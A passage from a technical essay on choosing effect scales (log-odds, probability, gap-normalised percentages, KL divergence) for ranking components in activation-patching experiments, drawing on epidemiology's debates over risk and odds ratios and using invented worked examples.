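log-odds of the mean patched probability − log-odds of the mean baseline probability.

The baseline term is the same for every component, and the patched term rises whenever the mean patched probability rises. Signed effects in pooled log-odds therefore rank the components in the same order as their average effects in probability. Converting a paper's average probabilities to log-odds changes the spacing between the components but doesn't undo the saturation.

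This order can differ from the order by average log-odds. For example, on the same two prompts, one head might raise the log-odds of both by 2, while another raises only the log-odds of the prompt at −3, by 3.

| Measure | Head that raises both by 2 | Head that raises one by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect in log-odds | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean effect in probability | 0.131 | 0.226 |
| Effect in pooled log-odds | 0.54 | 0.98 |

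Non-collapsibility alone can't cause a reversal like this on a single set of prompts. If one head raised every prompt's log-odds by 2 and another raised every prompt's by 1, patching the first would give the higher value on every prompt, so it would rank first on every increasing scale, with or without pooling. The heads in the table switch ranks because their effects vary from prompt to prompt.

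### Comparing prompt sets and models

Constant effects cause problems when the prompts or the model change. In the table, a component always raises the log-odds by 2. Half the prompts start with log-odds above zero and half start the same distance below, so the mean baseline probability is 50% in every row.

| Baseline log-odds | Mean probability after the patch | Rise in pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|
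| 0 on all prompts | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.842 | 1.67 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| −4 and 4 | 0.558 | 0.23 |

The same effect looks weaker when the baselines vary more across prompts. A small model that is undecided on every prompt and a large model that is confidently right on half of them and confidently wrong on the rest could both average 50%. If the large model's baseline log-odds were −3 and 3, a head that adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt would look almost four times as strong in the small model, measured by the log-odds of the average probability. Even a head that adds only 1 in the small model would look stronger than one that adds 2 in the large model.

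Meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate medical trials, has this problem too. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, imagine three trials of a drug that lowers the log-odds of lung disease by 0.5 in everyone. One trial enrols smokers, whose baseline log-odds are 0, another enrols non-smokers, whose baseline is −2, and the third enrols equal numbers of each. The mixed trial finds an effect of −0.425, which is 15% smaller. The usual model for trials whose results differ treats the differences as random variation around a common effect, but mixing the groups always shrinks the effect, so the combined estimate is too small.

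Campbell and Jansen suspect that in medicine the bias is usually small compared with a typical trial's sampling error. They suggest looking more closely when baselines span more than one or two units of log-odds. A language model's baselines can easily span more than that, since prompts with answer probabilities of 5% and 95% are almost six units apart.

The drift can also look like a trend. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) simulated a treatment that always raised the log-odds by 1, in patients whose unmeasured frailty varied less and less over five time points. The estimated odds ratio still rose at each step towards the true value of 2.72. A head tracked through training could show the same pattern if the model's baselines on different prompts became more similar. The paper also reports intensive-care data in which the odds ratio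 rose from 1.68 at one visit to 5.7 at the next, though a real change in the effect might also explain this.

When they repeated the simulation with a continuous outcome and measured the effect as a difference in means, the estimates stayed flat. Interpretability researchers can do the same because they can measure a model's log-odds on every prompt, whereas epidemiologists can't observe an individual patient's. They can treat the log-odds as a continuous outcome and average the differences from the baseline, which gives 2 in every row of the table.

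Switching to probability wouldn't help with this comparison. Changes in probability are collapsible, but the average change in the table still falls from 0.381 to 0.058, because a constant effect in log-odds isn't constant in probability.

### Averaging inside a single prompt

A reasoning model writes a different chain of reasoning each time it answers, so pooling can happen before the researcher averages over any prompts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain is an inadequate basis for causal claims, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains a prompt can produce. In one experiment, they had a 14-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions 100 times each, with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and measured how often it gave the hinted answer.

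A rate like this is an average over chains:

P(answer | prompt) = average over chains of P(answer | prompt, chain)

The log-odds of the rate are therefore pooled log-odds, even though there is only one prompt. This matters a lot because the model is usually almost certain of its answer by the end of a chain, as Mishra found with pruning. Suppose half the chains end with log-odds of 6 for the right answer and half with −6. A head that adds 2 to the log-odds at the moment of answering raises the rate of right answers from 50% to 50.9%, which raises the pooled log-odds by 0.035. A head that acts earlier and increases the share of chains ending at 6 from 50% to 60% raises the pooled log-odds by 0.40.

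The comparison is fair if the question is what determines the model's answers, since the reasoning has mostly determined the answer before the model gives it. But the comparison doesn't show that the first head has little effect on the logits. Measuring that effect requires holding the chain fixed, computing the effect for each chain, and averaging the effects.

Macar and colleagues avoid the problem in their study of how Qwen3-8B, an open model, judges job applicants. They score a sentence in the reasoning by how much the probability of a "yes" changes after the model writes it, and average these changes over many chains. For other decisions they use KL divergence between answer distributions estimated by resampling, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) does the same with 100 continuations for each case. KL on pooled answers can hide opposing effects. If an intervention raises the probability of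 a "yes" from 50% to 90% in half the chains and lowers it from 50% to 10% in the rest, the overall rate stays at 50% and the pooled KL is zero, while the average KL for the separate chains is 0.51.

### Dividing by the gap

When researchers report effects as percentages of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, there are again two ways to average over prompts. If e(i) is a component's effect on prompt i and g(i) is the gap, the researcher can report either

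Σ e(i) / Σ g(i), the total effect divided by the total gap, or

(1/n) Σ [e(i) / g(i)], the mean of the percentages.

The total gap is the same for every component, so dividing by it changes the units but not the ranking, provided the total is positive. Dividing by each prompt's own gap reweights the prompts. One logit of effect counts 16 times as much on a prompt with a gap of 0.5 as on a prompt with a gap of 8. Suppose that, across these two prompts, head A's only effect is 2 logits on the large-gap prompt and head B's only effect is 0.2 logits on the small-gap prompt. Head A has the larger mean effect in logits (1 versus 0.1), but head B has the larger mean after each effect is divided by its prompt's gap (0.2 versus 0.125).

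| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect in logits | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total effect ÷ total gap | 23.5% | 2.4% |
| Mean of percentages | 12.5% | 20.0% |

Head B ranks first by mean percentage, though its effect in logits is a tenth of head A's. If the small gap were 0.02, head B would score 1,000% on that prompt and 500% on average, and if the gap were −0.02, its average would be −500%.

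Total effect divided by total gap is a weighted average of the percentages, with each prompt weighted by its gap. The risk ratio is collapsible for the same reason, with the baseline risks as weights.

Papers use both versions, sometimes with the same formula. *Reason to Rote* (2025) averages the right answer's logit over all prompt pairs and then computes one percentage. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) computes a percentage for each sample and then averages the percentages. In a related choice, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scales its logit margins by one number for the whole dataset, because scaling each input separately would inflate noise where the model has little confidence.

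### Prompts with almost no gap

Researchers also score circuits this way. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's percentage depends heavily on seemingly insignificant experimental choices. They also pointed out that a circuit that works well on average can score very differently from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues set out to explain the worst of these scores.

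One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement, in which the model should follow a plural subject with a plural verb. They subtracted the total probability of the wrong verb forms from that of the right ones, and defined the gap as the difference in this value between the clean and corrupted prompts. They then divided a circuit's gap by the full model's, and the circuit's unfaithfulness score is the distance of that ratio from 1. In GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts from one sentence template had low scores, but one had a score of about 20. They had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so a bad compromise between prompts can't explain the high score. For that same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and some larger circuits scored about 80.

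The extreme scores came from prompts on which the full model's gap was close to zero. Dividing any noisy error by a small gap tends to produce a large value, so this alone proves little. Wu and colleagues also found that the error before dividing was generally smaller on those prompts. There were exceptions, and on the later-year task they saw the trend only after leaving out the prompts with the largest gaps. Still, this is good evidence that the divisor, rather than a badly chosen circuit, produced the extreme scores.

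They attribute part of the pattern to what they call selective contribution scaling. On a prompt with a larger gap, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many weak edges contribute about the same. Suppose a circuit's edges contribute 9 units on one prompt and the edges it leaves out contribute 1. On a prompt with a smaller gap, the contributions might be 1 and 0.8. The circuit misses 10% of the larger gap and 44% of the smaller one, although its absolute error is slightly lower on the second prompt.

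A score of 20 requires more than that, because the circuit's error must be 20 times the whole gap. Contributions that cancel could produce an error that large. If some edges contribute +1.00 and others −0.95, the gap is 0.05, and a circuit that leaves out the negative edges has an unfaithfulness of 19.

Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals. Circuit discovery usually ranks edges by their average score over all prompts, so a measure based on totals matches the search criterion. It is also less affected by prompts where the corruption barely changes the model's response and there is little behaviour to explain.

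This seems right for prompts of a single kind. With a mixture, the total mostly reflects whichever kind has the largest gaps. That could matter, because Wu and colleagues themselves found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits had almost no edges in common. In one case, they applied one prompt's circuit to a prompt with a different template. The full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. An average over both templates, however it is normalised, would describe a mechanism that the model may not use for either. Reporting each template separately avoids this.

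Other researchers keep the percentages but drop prompt pairs with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this, leaving 229 of 256 pairs on one task. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied how five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters carry out logical deductions in writing. They looked for the heads responsible for choosing which premise to use, when to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. They ranked the heads by the average share of the logit-difference gap that denoising each one restored. They used a fixed cutoff, including only pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 logits, because a gap near zero could produce a score large enough to dominate the average.

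The cutoff prevents extremely large ratios, but pairs with small gaps still get more weight. An effect of 0.1 logits counts as 20% on a pair with a gap of 0.5 and as 1% on a pair with a gap of 10. The cutoff also removes every pair on which the corruption moved the logits the wrong way, so the ranking describes only prompts on which the corruption worked.

The heads Nguyen and colleagues selected clearly matter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the top 30 heads for a decision (about 3% of the total) restored nearly all of the gap on new prompts for choosing premises and rules. In all the models they tested, zero-ablating the top heads for the three decisions together reduced accuracy on individual reasoning steps to almost zero, while removing random heads did far less damage. These tests support the selected set as a whole but provide little evidence about the order within it or about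 heads that narrowly missed selection. Recomputing the ranking with cutoffs of 0.25 and 1, or with total effect divided by total gap, would show how much of that order depends on the prompts with small gaps.

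## Choosing a scale for the question asked

Epidemiologists have argued about which effect measure to report since at least 1958, when Mindel Sheps asked whether researchers should count the living or the dead. They still disagree, partly because they want the number for different purposes. Interpretability researchers face the same choice, and their purpose often determines which scale to use.

### Who benefits most

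VanderWeele and Knol argue that differences in risk show whom to treat when resources are limited. In one of their examples, two groups of patients could use a drug, but only 100 doses are available.

| | Cured without the drug | Cured with the drug | Ratio | Extra cures from 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2% | 5% | 2.50 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 4% | 9% | 2.25 | 5 |

Anyone who chooses by the ratio gives the doses to group 1 and cures two fewer people. The odds ratio leads to the same mistake (2.58 for group 1 against 2.37 for group 2). Both ratios compare each group with its own starting point, and group 2 starts higher.

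VanderWeele and Knol also describe a real case. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same amount in women with and without a mutation called factor V Leiden. But carriers have about seven times the baseline risk, so the same ratio means about seven times as many extra clots. From the ratio alone, a woman might wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when she decides whether to take contraceptives.

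A risk difference may apply only to people like those in the study. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use data on blood pressure drugs and strokes over five years. Treatment lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in patients who started at 1.5%, and by 8 points in patients who started at 20%. A doctor whose patient has a 10% risk can't use either figure directly. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, which suggests that treatment would lower this patient's risk to 6%. Huitfeldt (2022) reports in *Mindel C. Sheps* that this is the method given to doctors in two standard guides to medical evidence, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines.

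### One number for every baseline

Multiplying a baseline risk by a risk ratio can give impossible answers. If someone with a 50% baseline risk takes a drug with a risk ratio of 2.5, the predicted risk is 125%. With an odds ratio of 2.5, it is 71%, and no odds ratio gives a risk above 100%.

This is a large part of the case for odds ratios. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, 2022) argues that they should replace risk ratios in clinical research. The paper treats non-collapsibility as an expected property of the odds ratio, not a bias. It recommends that researchers do the analysis with odds ratios and convert the result to risks only to interpret it.

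A measure that can stay constant at every baseline can also be collapsible. A risk ratio of 0.6, for example, gives a possible risk at any baseline because it only lowers the risk. For a treatment that raises the risk, we can apply a ratio to the chance of escaping the outcome instead. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) recommends a measure that switches between these two ratios depending on the direction of the effect. This measure is collapsible and never predicts an impossible risk.

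Whether odds ratios are constant is a separate, empirical question. *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021) accuses Doi and colleagues of circular reasoning, because they assume a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then show that it is constant in that model. Xiao and colleagues examined how odds ratios and risk ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses. Neither measure was constant everywhere, and which one varied less depended on the setting. They recommend reporting how the effect changes with baseline risk.

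Such correlations are hard to interpret in medicine, because each trial's estimate of baseline risk is also used to calculate its ratio. A baseline that is overestimated by chance therefore makes the ratio too low. Patching experiments don't have this problem, because their baselines are exact.

Odds ratios are also easy to misread as risk ratios. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome. Twenty-four reported an odds ratio, and in five of those it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. Converting the result to risks, as Doi and colleagues advise, would prevent this misreading.

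### Effects that carry over

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues treat stability between groups as the most important criterion for choosing a measure, because a doctor can apply a published effect to a new patient only if it stays the same. Colnet and colleagues show that which measure is stable depends on what the treatment does. They borrow an example in which the "treatment" is Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived the study period.

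| Risk of death without the game | With the game | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 75% | 5 points | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.83 |

The survival ratio is the chance of surviving with the game divided by the chance without it. It is always 5/6, because the game can only kill people who would otherwise have lived. For a treatment that only prevents deaths, the same reasoning favours the ordinary risk ratio, because the treatment can only help people who would otherwise have died. The stroke data fit this pattern.

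The rule requires that the treatment not harm some people while helping others, and that the share of people it affects not depend on their baseline risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues call these strong assumptions. Colnet and colleagues also argue that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over to a new population, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, not for everything that predicts the outcome. This advantage disappears in the roulette example because the baseline risk changes the risk difference.

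Even a constant odds ratio may not carry over once groups are pooled, as Chandler and Ishak (2026) point out in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*. Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues (2025) favour neither pooled nor separate effects in *Marginal and conditional summary measures*. A doctor can use an effect for patients with given characteristics, while a policymaker often needs a pooled effect.

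A component's effect could be constant on one scale and vary on another. If noising a head shifts the logits by a fixed amount, its effect is constant in log-odds. If noising it ruins one in six right answers and never corrects a wrong one, its effect is constant as a ratio, because accuracy always falls to 5/6 of its original value. The drop in percentage points still varies, from 15 points on an easy set of prompts (90% to 75%) to 5 points on a hard set (30% to 25%).

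### Questions about models

Logit difference is usually the best scale for finding out what makes a model output "Mary" rather than "John", because components add to the logits almost directly. It works less well if the answer chosen for comparison isn't the right answer's strongest competitor. Suppose the right answer, "Paris", has a logit of 15, the comparison answer, "Kyoto", has 10, and the model's top answer, "Rome", has 16. A head that lowers the logit for "Kyoto" by 3 gets a large score, but the model still outputs "Rome". The margin over the strongest competitor, or the log-odds, would be a better score here.

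Researchers who want to know which components change the model's behaviour can reason as VanderWeele and Knol do about the 100 doses. If users sample one answer to each prompt, the expected change in the number of right answers is the average change in the probability of the right answer multiplied by the number of prompts. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the change in accuracy measures this directly.

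The change in each token's probability can mislead when an answer is long. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and is right only if every token is right. Removing an attention head lowers the probability of each right token from 99.9% to 99%, a change of less than one percentage point, but the probability of the whole solution falls from 82% to 13%. It is safer to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens and then convert the total to a probability.

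Log-probability is the natural scale for measuring what a component contributes to training loss. But the components that matter most for loss aren't always the ones that matter most for getting answers right. Suppose removing one head lowers the right answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% on a single prompt, which adds 2.3 to the total loss. Removing another lowers it from 55% to 45% on each of ten prompts, which adds only 2.0. The first head ranks higher on this scale, even though removing it changes no answers and removing the second could change ten.

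KL divergence suits researchers who want to check whether a change disturbs the output at all, for example when they compress a model and need it to behave as before. It is a poor choice for finding components that suppress a rare but harmful output. If noising a head raises the probability of such a token from 0.01% to 1% and leaves the other tokens' relative probabilities unchanged, KL is only 0.0095, even though the token becomes 100 times as likely and its log-odds rise by 4.6.

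### The model's own choice

These scales mostly measure support for the right answer, which is the wrong target for explaining what the model does when it makes a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits give the same answers as the full model, and scored the full model's right and wrong answers separately.

With everything outside it mean-ablated, the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small recovered 95.6% of the logit difference. It gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Guessing between the two names would have matched half of the mistakes. The circuit is therefore better at the task than the model is, so it explains the model's mistakes poorly.

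An average logit difference can't show this because the mistakes are so rare. In one test set, the model got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong. Changing the logit difference by 1 on all 225 would move the average by less than 0.01.

The three automated circuits reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's mistakes, even though all three were found with KL, which compares the circuit with the model and not with the right answer. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in the search. The share of mistakes reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

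Rarity also doesn't fully explain why circuits keep a smaller share of wrong answers than right ones. On a set of science questions, the Gemma model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small error in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the John and Mary task remained.

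The mistakes that the 26-head circuit fails to reproduce do seem to have a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This was better than adding comparable random heads or biasing the output towards the wrong name.

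One remedy when ranking components is to measure the logit of the model's own answer minus that of its closest competitor, and to average this difference separately over right and wrong answers. A head that pushes the model towards a mistake then counts as part of the reason for that mistake, whereas with the usual logit difference it would count only as harmful.

### Testing which scale carries over

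Because interpretability researchers can run every prompt with and without a patch, they can test which scale gives the most stable effect for a particular component:

1. Calculate the component's average effect on one set of prompts, separately for each scale.
2. On a second set, add that average to each prompt's baseline on the same scale and convert the result to a probability.
3. Compare the predictions with the probabilities measured after patching.

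Comparing predictions avoids the problem that a spread of 0.2 means something different in logits and in probability.

Here are invented data for three heads on 40 prompts. The model can answer only "yes" or "no", so logit difference and log-odds are the same. Each number is the right answer's lead in logits.

| | 20 close prompts | 20 confident prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 4 |
| Head A noised | −2 | −0.5 |
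| Head B noised | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Head C noised | −1 | 3 |

Suppose 40 new prompts behave in the same way. This table gives the average error of the predicted probabilities.

| Head | Constant effect in logit difference | Constant effect in log-probability | Constant effect in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

A different scale fits each head best. The effect of noising head C is closest to a fixed shift in logits. Noising head B removes a roughly fixed fraction of the right answer's probability, 25% on close prompts and 32% on confident ones. Noising head A lowers that probability by about 0.61 on both kinds of prompt, but it can't do so on prompts where the probability starts below 0.61. The new prompts should therefore cover a wider range of baseline probabilities than the first set, or a coincidence like this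 could be mistaken for a stable effect.

The most stable scale is the best one for predicting what a component will do on new prompts, but it isn't necessarily the right one for a ranking. The researcher can make predictions on the stable scale, then convert them to whichever scale fits the question. Doi and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, but they assume the constant scale rather than testing for it.

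### Reporting a ranking

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes that before drawing a conclusion about a mechanism, researchers should ask how much of that conclusion depends on how they measured the mechanism. It cites Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments as one reason. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify what researchers should report in a paper.

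Epidemiology has more specific advice. Knol and VanderWeele, in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, ask researchers to compare every group with the same reference group, to report interaction on both the additive and the ratio scale with confidence intervals, and to list what they adjusted for. They also encourage including the raw counts so that readers can do their own calculations. The advice was needed because only 11% of the studies in an earlier survey reported both the separate and the joint effects of two exposures.

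A similar procedure for ranking components could be:

1. State the question, the pair of prompts, and whether the patch is noising or denoising.
2. Publish the baseline and patched outputs for every prompt.
3. Rank the components on the scale that fits the question and on a few others.
4. Compare the cumulative curves of components that are close together or change places.
5. Resample the prompts and rank the components again.
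6. Report a tie wherever the order is unstable.

The table applies this to the three invented heads. Each resample draws 40 prompts at random with replacement from the original 40, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The last column shows how often heads B and C keep their original order across the resamples.

| Scale | Head A | Head B | Head C | More important of B and C | Resamples that agree |
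|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3.75 | −2.05 | −1.50 | B | 98% |
| Log-probability | −1.38 | −0.33 | −0.52 | C | 98% |
| Probability | −0.608 | −0.248 | −0.246 | B | 56% |
| KL divergence | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.24 | C | 79% |
| Right answers lost | 40 | 0 | 20 | C | Almost 100% |

On every prompt, the right answer scores lower after noising head A than after noising B or C, so A ranks first on every increasing scale and in every resample.

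The curves for B and C cross. Noising C gives lower scores than noising B on the close prompts but higher scores on the confident ones. Each kind of prompt makes up half of the data, so the crossing isn't due to a few odd prompts at one end.

If we require 95% of resamples to agree, the order depends on the question:

- For what separates "yes" from "no" in logits, the ranking is A, B, C.
- For training loss, it is A, C, B.
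- For behaviour when users sample the answers, A is first, and B and C are tied.
- For behaviour when the model always gives its most likely answer, it is A, C, B.
- For any disturbance to the output, A is first, and B and C are tied.

The 95% cutoff is only a convention. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so some pairs will pass it by luck.

More prompts would reduce some of this uncertainty but not all of it. With 4,000 prompts in the same proportions, only about 65% of resamples would agree on how the two heads rank in probability, because their effects are almost the same on that scale. Agreement would approach 100% in both logit difference and log-probability, but these two scales would rank the heads in opposite orders.

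Resampling individual prompts can make a ranking look more stable than it is. If 40 prompts come from only four sentence templates, they are closer to four independent examples than to 40, so the researcher should resample whole templates.
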